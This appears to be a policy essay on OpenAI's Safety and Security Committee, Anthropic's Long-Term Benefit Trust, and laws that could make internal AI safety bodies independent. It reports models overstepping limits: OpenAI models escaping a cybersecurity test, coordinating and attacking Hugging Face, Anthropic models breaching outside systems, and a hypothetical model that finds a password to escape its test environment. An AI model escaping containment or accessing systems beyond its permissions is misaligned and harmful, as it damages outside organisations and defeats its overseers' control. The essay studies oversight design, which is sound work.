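The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

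Suppose OpenAI's staff finish a model that stays below every risk threshold in the company's own rules, but testers find that it often lies about what it has done. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the SSC could respond as follows:

1. Kolter, as chair, can attend the meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
2. The committee can require more safeguards or halt the release, even though the model has passed the thresholds.
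3. Members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same limit applies to the company's directors on safety matters, so they may not release the model because a delay would cost shareholders money.
4. If managers released the model anyway, the company would break a contract with the nonprofit that gives the SSC an "effective approval right". The Attorney General could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

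The SSC cannot bring that case itself, because the only parties to the memorandum are the Attorney General and the nonprofit. If managers overrode the committee, the Attorney General or the nonprofit's board would decide whether to sue, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

The approval right extends beyond releases to safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", which should include how the company trains and tests a model it never means to sell. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. For example, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

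The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, and send copies of the approval contract and any material amendments. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The notice clause implies the committee's authority can change, but the Attorney General could argue that reducing it would break the agreement, because OpenAI also promised that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases.

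The memorandum requires senior company staff to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. It schedules no such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At these meetings, the office may therefore have to ask managers themselves whether they listen to the SSC.

Delaware's Attorney General obtained nearly the same commitments as conditions for a Statement of No Objection, which she announced on 28 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice lists among them the SSC's power to halt releases, the chair's access to information and the limit on what directors may consider. A second supervisor is useful because either office could lose interest after an election.

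### How much of this was new

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The wording of the memorandum supports his account.

| Provision | Before the restructuring | Under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of safety decisions | Existing practice | A contract between the company and the nonprofit |
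| Halting a release | An existing power | The same power, with notice to the Attorney General of material changes |
| The chair's position | A director of the nonprofit, whose board governed the whole business | A director of the nonprofit only, who can observe the company's board |
| Staff and technology | Within the same nonprofit-controlled group | A contractual right to the company's support |
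| Other directors outside the company's board | No separate public benefit corporation | At least one more within a year |
| Supervision | General charity law | Regular meetings, a named court, and no exit without the Attorney General's consent |

After the restructuring, the business had its own board and investors with ordinary shares, so the nonprofit needed a way to keep watching it. The provisions on the chair, the staff and the extra director mainly address that need. They were new, but they may have left the SSC no more independent than it had been in September 2024.

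The agreement mainly adds supervision. Previously, OpenAI's board could have reduced the committee's powers by passing another resolution. The board now has to warn an official who can take it to court. This protection matters most when somebody wants to weaken the committee, and OpenAI has announced no such change.

Simply comparing the committee before and after October 2025 is therefore a poor way to test the effect of legal recognition, because the committee's powers barely changed and OpenAI's corporate structure and models changed a great deal.

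### Two formal delays without dates

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he had to answer questions in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and testified about the two formal requests for a delay. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, and Lopatto and Field covered the testimony for The Verge, but neither source dates the requests.

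By the time of the testimony, the committee had had the power to delay releases for about 20 months, 13 of them before the memorandum. If a request was equally likely in any month, each of the two requests had roughly a two in three chance of coming before the memorandum, and the chance that both did was a little under half. The calculation is crude, because OpenAI's models became more capable over the period and probably gave the committee more to worry about. But it shows that two requests are weak evidence about the effect of the agreement.

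Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Managers may have respected that authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The memorandum lets the committee require a delay, but Kolter spoke of requesting one. Even so, two formal requests are more than most Israeli hospital ethics committees could report after several years with binding powers.

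### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should never have happened.

The model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI was not planning to release it, so a committee that reviewed only releases would have had nothing to decide. The SSC's approval right also covers development practices, which probably included the tests, but the SSC could act only if someone told it about the danger.

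An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders handling a related security problem did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. If the warning did not reach those leaders, it probably did not reach the board either, and Kolter's right to the board's information would have helped little.

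OpenAI has not said publicly when the SSC first heard of these problems. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's August account of the incident does not mention the committee. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Those rules could give the SSC a role, for instance by requiring staff to tell Kolter within a day of a serious escape, but OpenAI's summary does not mention one.

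The company also paused some training, tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended its monitoring. It allowed two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Casar (2026), a member of Congress from Texas, called OpenAI's reply to his questions insufficient and objected that the investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May.

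In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal of Connecticut asked when the SSC learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company or its board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for answers by 24 September, but a senator's letter, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company to reply.

California's Attorney General is investigating the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement. He is a party to the memorandum and also enforces SB 53, so he could act under either if he finds a breach. He could also ask what the SSC knew, which would be the first known use of his supervision to check on the committee. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of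 a broader consumer protection investigation.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, on the grounds that the company could have foreseen and avoided the incident. This is a reasonable cause for concern but does not prove a breach. Security staff can misjudge a danger without anyone weighing it against profit, and the memorandum does not guarantee that they will always be right.

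### A second director outside the company's board

The memorandum's clearest effect so far has been on who sits on the nonprofit's board. It required the nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021.

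Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, but OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's announcement also links the appointment to OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general.

OpenAI's other recent appointments suggest that the agreement made a difference. In July 2026, it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Their companies, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers. Without a deadline, the next director might well have joined both boards too.

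OpenAI did more than the memorandum required when it chose a safety expert and put him on the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the new director puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk enough. He also writes that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge companies by behaviour they can verify.

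If OpenAI had wanted only a compliant member, it probably would not have chosen him. The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, calling the appointment the bare minimum and suggesting that it looked like a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. The deadline explains why OpenAI needed another director who did not sit on the company's board, and the uproar may explain why it wanted a well-known critic of the industry's safeguards.

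Christiano's appointment to the committee deprives the government of some of his expertise. He is also a senior adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. In that role, he will now recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added new protections and found that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor.

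The overview does not mention the SSC. Since the committee has an approval right, it presumably approved the release or chose not to object. It may also have asked for some of the new protections. Outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the model closely or just accepted the staff's conclusions.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company attributed the delay to security concerns its researchers had raised, but does not mention the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

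The delay therefore should not count as the SSC's third delay. It cannot be one of the first two, because it came four months after Kolter's testimony. OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

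The SSC had the same legal powers when OpenAI released the first model as when OpenAI held back the second, so those powers cannot explain why the decisions differed, though they may have influenced both.

### Staff, shared directors and secrecy

The SSC's members are part-time directors who must judge highly complex software. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. Those people can give the committee excellent information, but they work for the company it oversees. If the committee had a small staff of its own, they could check test results or suggest questions for Kolter to ask.

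In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had dedicated staff to support its oversight of the company. It had hired people to manage its grants, but it had no chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the nonprofit's supervisory role.

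Nine of the eleven directors on the nonprofit's board also sit on the company's board, which could make staffing harder to fix than the memorandum suggests. The memorandum lets the nonprofit's board make the final decision on what support the nonprofit reasonably needs. But if the SSC asked for ten full-time researchers and the company offered two, mostly the same people would be on both sides of the dispute. The same nine would also hold a majority if the nonprofit's board voted on replacing Kolter as chair, and the memorandum doesn't specify grounds for removal.

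Not For Private Gain also counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. Directors with such ties can still make good decisions about safety. Shared directors may help the SSC because they know what the company is planning, but to stop a very profitable model, the committee would need support from people who had just heard the case for releasing it.

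OpenAI has some good reasons to keep the committee's work confidential. A public account of why the SSC delayed a model could reveal how to misuse it, and managers might be less frank if they expected their words to be published. But OpenAI could still publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how often it required changes and how long its delays lasted. IRBs also rarely publish their reasoning, but federal inspectors can read their minutes.

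The memorandum offers one possible remedy by requiring OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. OpenAI had published none by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance, and the first was due about the end of October. The group asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the SSC had used its powers, what resources it had, and how it had learned of the Hugging Face incident. The memorandum does not require any of this, so a report that never mentioned the SSC could still comply.

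When OpenAI signed the agreement, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper (quoted in O'Brien). He was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. In September 2026 he also signed Not For Private Gain's assessment, and one of its main complaints was the lack of visible staff.

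### Who can speak to outsiders?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

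The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Without the investigation's findings and the messages, outsiders cannot decide between these accounts.

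The dispute exposes a gap in the law whichever account is right. SB 53's protection for employees covers reports to the authorities or to a superior, and METR is neither, even when a company has invited it to examine a model. A researcher who gives an outside evaluator more detail than managers intended may therefore have no protection under that provision. Companies need to protect secrets, since a document about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. A law could allow for this by protecting disclosures to approved evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential.

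The 2025 memorandum does not protect employees either. It gives Kolter access to the information that reaches the company's board, but it does not give researchers the right to contact him directly. The SSC most needs to hear from researchers directly when managers have misunderstood a danger, as they seem to have done before the Hugging Face incident. If employees think an honest warning could get them fired, the committee will mainly hear what managers choose to pass on.

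### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and the number rises in stages to a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic's board picked the first group. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

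The trust cannot halt a model. If the trustees thought a planned release was too dangerous, they could raise it with the directors they had chosen and, in an extreme case, replace them. This could change the company's direction over several months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away. The trustees also receive advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company.

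The trustees' choices for Anthropic's board include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 they chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. All three have run large companies, and none is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan does have experience in an industry where companies need outside approval before selling a product.

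| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Board resolution, contract, and agreements with two attorneys general | Company charter and a trust under Delaware law |
| Main power | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Elects a majority of the company's directors |
| Who chooses members | The nonprofit's board, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board | The existing trustees |
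| Who can enforce the arrangement | California's Attorney General and the nonprofit | The company and certain long-term shareholders |
| Protection against change | Notice to the Attorney General, who must also consent to ending the memorandum | Large majorities of shareholders can change the trust without its consent |

The trust's appointments are more independent than the SSC's, because the people the trust oversees do not choose its members. A trustee who annoys the chief executive also has less to fear from the company's directors than an SSC member does. But the SSC has more direct power over individual models.

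The trust's weakest point is that a large enough majority of shareholders can amend it. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and says the required majority grows as the trust gains power. The company argued that the structure was untested and that it needed a way to correct mistakes. That is sensible, since trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue their own aims, and nobody could remove them. But the provision gives power over the trust to the investors whose financial interests it is supposed to counterbalance. In 2024 the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published the details outsiders would need to judge how easily shareholders could override it.

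No public authority has to consent to such a change under an agreement like OpenAI's. The lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman explained in 2023 that Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Shareholders who value safety could use this right, but they would be suing to protect a limit on their own power.

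Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives it a legal reason to describe the trust accurately. A company that sells shares to the US public must file its charter and describe the provisions that could prevent a takeover, and investors can sue if the description is materially false. But securities law does not require Anthropic to keep the trust.

The listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance profit against the company's stated public benefit. To sue, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. These cases concern directors' duties, so they would not give the trustees new powers, but many more shareholders could ask a court whether the directors had taken safety seriously.

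The record so far does not show which arrangement works better. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as more serious, partly because the models coordinated with each other and found previously unknown security flaws. The difference may be due more to how the companies ran their tests than to who chose their directors.

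OpenAI is planning its own stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. OpenAI would have to notify California's Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority. Anthropic's shareholders could weaken the trust without asking any official if enough of them agreed.

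## What must a law contain to make an internal body more independent?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but most of the people who could vote to replace its chair also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors but cannot halt a release. A legislature could require a body that has both powers. Schuett and colleagues list options for nearly every feature of an AI ethics board, but they wrote for companies, which can choose the options they like and change them later. A statute has to take some of those choices away from the company, although doing so has a drawback in each case.

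### Members, money and staff

A company that can dismiss committee members can influence their decisions without overruling them. To prevent this, a law could let the company propose members, let a regulator reject them, and allow removal only for listed reasons such as misconduct or long absence. If the company decides who gets a second term, it can also punish members for a refusal by not reappointing them. Limiting members to a single term of about five years avoids this, although the committee then loses people who have learned the work.

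Rules against removal also protect lazy or incompetent members, and a regulator may reject candidates for political reasons. The larger practical problem is that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for a developer. A law could admit some current and former employees as long as they never form a majority.

Part-time committee members tend to read only what managers have prepared for them. To address this, the law could guarantee a budget by requiring the company to pay for a small staff that the committee hires and directs. The amount could be set by a formula, such as a share of spending on model training, rather than negotiated each year. But such staff are scarce and expensive, and every extra person with access to an unreleased model adds a security risk.

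Internal auditors could do part of this work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses a standard scheme in which the managers who run a risky activity are the first line of defence, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. The auditors check whether the company's risk management and controls work, and report to the board. They could tell a safety committee that a team had skipped a test or kept an incomplete log, but they would not decide whether a model is safe to release.

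Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that a company hiring auditors has to balance their independence against the security of its information. Outside contractors are usually more independent, but employees make it easier to keep secrets. A legislature would face the same choice when deciding who should staff a committee.

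### Information, delays and reasons

A right to request documents is of little use to committee members who don't know that anything has gone wrong. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that apparently never reached the people who could have acted on them. A law could instead list events that employees must report directly to the committee within a day, such as a model escaping from a test environment. The list has to be short, because a committee that received every minor bug report would soon be as overloaded as the research boards of the 1990s.

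The duty to report must also cover unreleased models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breakouts from tests last summer, but none of the breakouts triggered California's law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake.

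A company can easily ignore advice, as Axon did with its board. If the body has a permanent veto instead, its part-time members may hesitate to use it on the company's main product. The power to delay a release for a fixed period, say 30 days, is easier to use and does less harm if the decision is wrong.

The cost of delay can still be large. If each day of delay costs a company $5 million in lost profit, a 30-day delay costs $150 million. To be worthwhile on average, that delay must have at least a 15 percent chance of preventing an accident that would do $1 billion in damage. For a disaster that would do $100 billion, 0.15 percent is enough. The committee should therefore be much more willing to delay when the possible harm is enormous, even if it is unlikely. Managers would have less reason to delay, because the company would bear the whole cost of the delay but probably only part of the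 damage.

Once the delay ends, managers could go ahead against the committee's advice, but only after sending the regulator their full reasons and publishing a summary, both under the name of a responsible executive. This would prevent them from overruling the committee quietly. Lawyers will probably make the summary as bland as they can, and managers may press members to soften their advice so that there is nothing to explain. The committee should therefore be able to publish its own short account of the disagreement.

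### Protection, inspection and liability

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protection. An outside expert on a safety committee may not be an employee, so a law should name committee members among those it protects, along with anyone who gives them information. Illinois has gone somewhat further than California by strengthening companies' duties on internal whistleblower reports, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

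With wider protection, an employee who expects dismissal for poor work could make a report just to gain that protection, and more people would see confidential material. Protecting only disclosures to the committee, the regulator and approved outside evaluators would reduce both problems.

A public authority also has to inspect the committee. Otherwise, a company can satisfy every rule only on paper. Federal inspections made research boards keep better minutes but did not clearly improve their judgement. A better inspection would compare what members asked for in several past decisions with what managers then did. Inspectors could also give the committee a file with a known flaw, as government investigators did when they sent an invented medical device to three research boards. Such inspections need inspectors who understand the technology, and governments compete for them with companies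 that pay far more.

The law should not give a company immunity just for having a committee. Texas rewards hospitals for completing a procedure, and some judges have treated untested grievance systems as proof of fairness. In AI, companies have sought legal credit for following other authorities' rules. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, objects that OpenAI's approach would exempt developers from California's rules if they complied with federal or international frameworks.

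An early version of another California bill, SB 813, might have protected developers from liability for models that an approved private body had certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The bill's provisions as of July 2026 include no such protection (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026).

A statute could require courts to consider what a committee found and how the company responded, and to give no weight to the committee's mere existence. But the committee's warnings would then become evidence against the company, so the company's lawyers would want members to write less down. Excluding drafts and private notes from evidence, while still admitting final decisions, would help.

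### Fourteen days under three statutes

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in 14 days. In an early test, the model found a password and used it to escape its test environment. Engineers closed the gap, and the model passed a second test. The managers' launch file describes only the second test. The developer's safety committee has five members, two of whom are employees.

| | Permission only | Duty to have a committee | Duty with powers and outside notice |
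|---|---|---|---|
| What members can learn | Whatever managers send | The launch file | The launch file, a log of serious test failures, and what engineers tell them directly |
| What they can demand | Nothing | A meeting before release and a written record | More tests and a 30-day delay |
| What they can disclose | Nothing without the company's consent | Minutes, if an inspector asks for them | Any delay or disagreement, to the regulator within a day |

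Under the first statute, a member asks whether the model has ever failed a safety test. A manager replies that it has passed. The member can ask again, but the company doesn't have to answer and can close the committee if it dislikes the questions. The company releases the model on Day 14.

Under the second statute, the committee meets on Day 9. The file looks complete, so four members recommend release, while one wants more tests. The minutes record both views, managers note the advice, and the release goes ahead on Day 14. A year later, the company may have replaced the dissenter, and an inspector who reads the minutes will find a properly run meeting and no mention of the escape.

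The third statute leads to a different two weeks:

1. On Day 1, the committee receives the log with the launch file, and members learn about the first test.
2. On Day 3, the committee's staff talk to the engineer who ran it. She explains that the repair removed that password but did nothing about the model's habit of looking for others.
3. On Day 5, the committee demands ten new tests, each in an environment with a different weakness.
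4. By Day 10, the model has escaped in two of them. The committee votes 3 to 2 for a 30-day delay and informs the regulator the next day.
5. On Day 14, the model stays inside the company. Managers can use the delay to retrain it, or wait until the delay ends and publish their reasons for releasing it anyway.

The third committee's powers depend on each other. Without the log, members would have read the same reassuring file as under the second statute. If managers could remove members at will, they could replace one of the three on Day 11 and hold another vote. Without notice to the regulator, managers could release the model during the delay and hope nobody outside found out.

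Even this committee would fail if the engineers had never logged the first test, and it would probably miss a problem that takes three months to find. If the model had been safe, the committee might have delayed it unnecessarily.

### What legislators have passed and proposed

Recent American proposals rely mainly on outside auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the first state law to require them for frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and annual audits begin in January 2028. The audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with modest standards will pass more easily. But auditors must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it has empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. An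 auditor could therefore ask how often managers went against an internal safety group's advice. No Californian official now has a routine reason to ask this.

California and New York both dropped similar requirements. California's SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opposition, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. As Constantin describes it, the request did not include independent audits.

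OpenAI has supported audits in other bills. In a letter to Governor Newsom, it backed them in a bill on chatbots for young people. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company also supported a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. SB 813, which sets up such a framework, has since become law and takes effect on 1 January, but the office of its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as voluntary, so developers don't have to seek an assessment.

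The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June and introduced the bill in July. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, June draft | Anthropic's draft |
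|---|---|---|---|
| Who can audit | An independent third party that the developer hires | Organisations with a federal licence | Evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | Twice a year | Periodically |
| Who learns the result | State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary | A federal centre, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | The Commerce Department within 72 hours, if there is an imminent danger |

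The details of Anthropic's draft come from two accounts of the leak. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

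Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The commercial boards that review drug trials face the same temptation. Anthropic seemed to recognise the danger in June, when it suggested in its policy framework that governments explore licences for evaluators and a shared fund to pay them. The company says the draft represents the framework's proposals, but the draft does not provide for licences.

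Hashim also thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates attacked it.

Both federal proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including Illinois's, so Congress could cancel the first compulsory audits before they begin. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Depending on the final wording, OpenAI might then argue that a California court could no longer enforce the SSC's decision to halt a release.

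### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic already lets outsiders review some of its work. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers of its own models, including some it had not released. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models pursuing goals of their own was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

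The reviewers saw the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, a conclusion that a reader outside the company could not have reached. But the reviewers relied solely on what Anthropic had chosen to write in the internal report, and they doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. DeepMind Health's panel had better terms, since it only had to give the company a few days' notice before publishing.

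Anthropic gave METR better terms for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could cut only non-public information from the review. METR could disclose any cuts and say whether they affected its findings. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that a section of the previous risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

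These reviews are evidence that evaluators can publicly disagree with a company that controls their access. But they came late, with the November review covering the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. The hypothetical committee had only two weeks, but it could act before the release.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That would give evaluators more information, but only a law or a binding agreement could stop Anthropic from withdrawing the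 access.

An outside review can also expose problems before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of model tests for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and found three. While gathering material for METR in August, it noticed a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Its staff might have found the gap eventually, but preparing to show the records to someone else led them to find it sooner.

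### Objections to relying on internal bodies

A duty that covers every large developer applies even to companies without a committee, but it may discourage companies from creating a better committee than the law requires. OpenAI's cautious framework for regulators suggests that companies promise less when an official can enforce the promise. Legislators can best address this by writing the committee's important powers into the statute, so that they don't depend on the company's generosity. Tougher rules may also slow research and burden smaller developers most, concerns that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) discusses in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Illinois limits the burden by applying its audit duty only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

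A more serious objection is that internal committees delay real regulation, because a company can point to its committee whenever legislators propose something stronger. In a 2024 letter, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter when it considered an earlier AI safety bill.

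The history of research boards gives this objection some support. Congress legislated eight years after the first federal requirement, and only once the Tuskegee study became a scandal. The boards may not have caused the delay, since Congress might have waited just as long without them.

The danger is greatest when a statute recognises weak oversight and also blocks stronger rules. Hashim makes this complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing. A law on internal committees can avoid this by leaving stronger state rules in place, letting a regulator raise the requirements, and giving legislators access to the committee's disagreements with management.

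Outside auditors don't work for the company and can apply the same standard to all its competitors, so critics of internal bodies might prefer to spend the effort on them, but AI auditing is barely a profession yet. TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois legislators that without national standards private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol News Illinois. Trade associations have an interest in saying so, but AI auditors do mostly lack the shared rules and professional discipline that accountants have. Licences and public standards would help but will take years to develop.

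Auditors also need someone inside the company to keep honest records and tell them where to look. A committee with its own staff can do both, and an auditor can expose a committee that never objects. The two are therefore more useful together, provided that managers don't choose both the auditor and the committee.

Amodei went further in a June 2026 essay, comparing frontier models to aircraft and arguing that the government should block or reverse a release if a model fails external safety tests. If a legislature could create only one institution to decide on releases, a competent licensing authority would be better than a committee inside the company, because it could refuse a release whether or not the developer was willing to accept oversight. But a licence required only at release would not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident. A committee with a right to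 hear about failed tests could have intervened in May.
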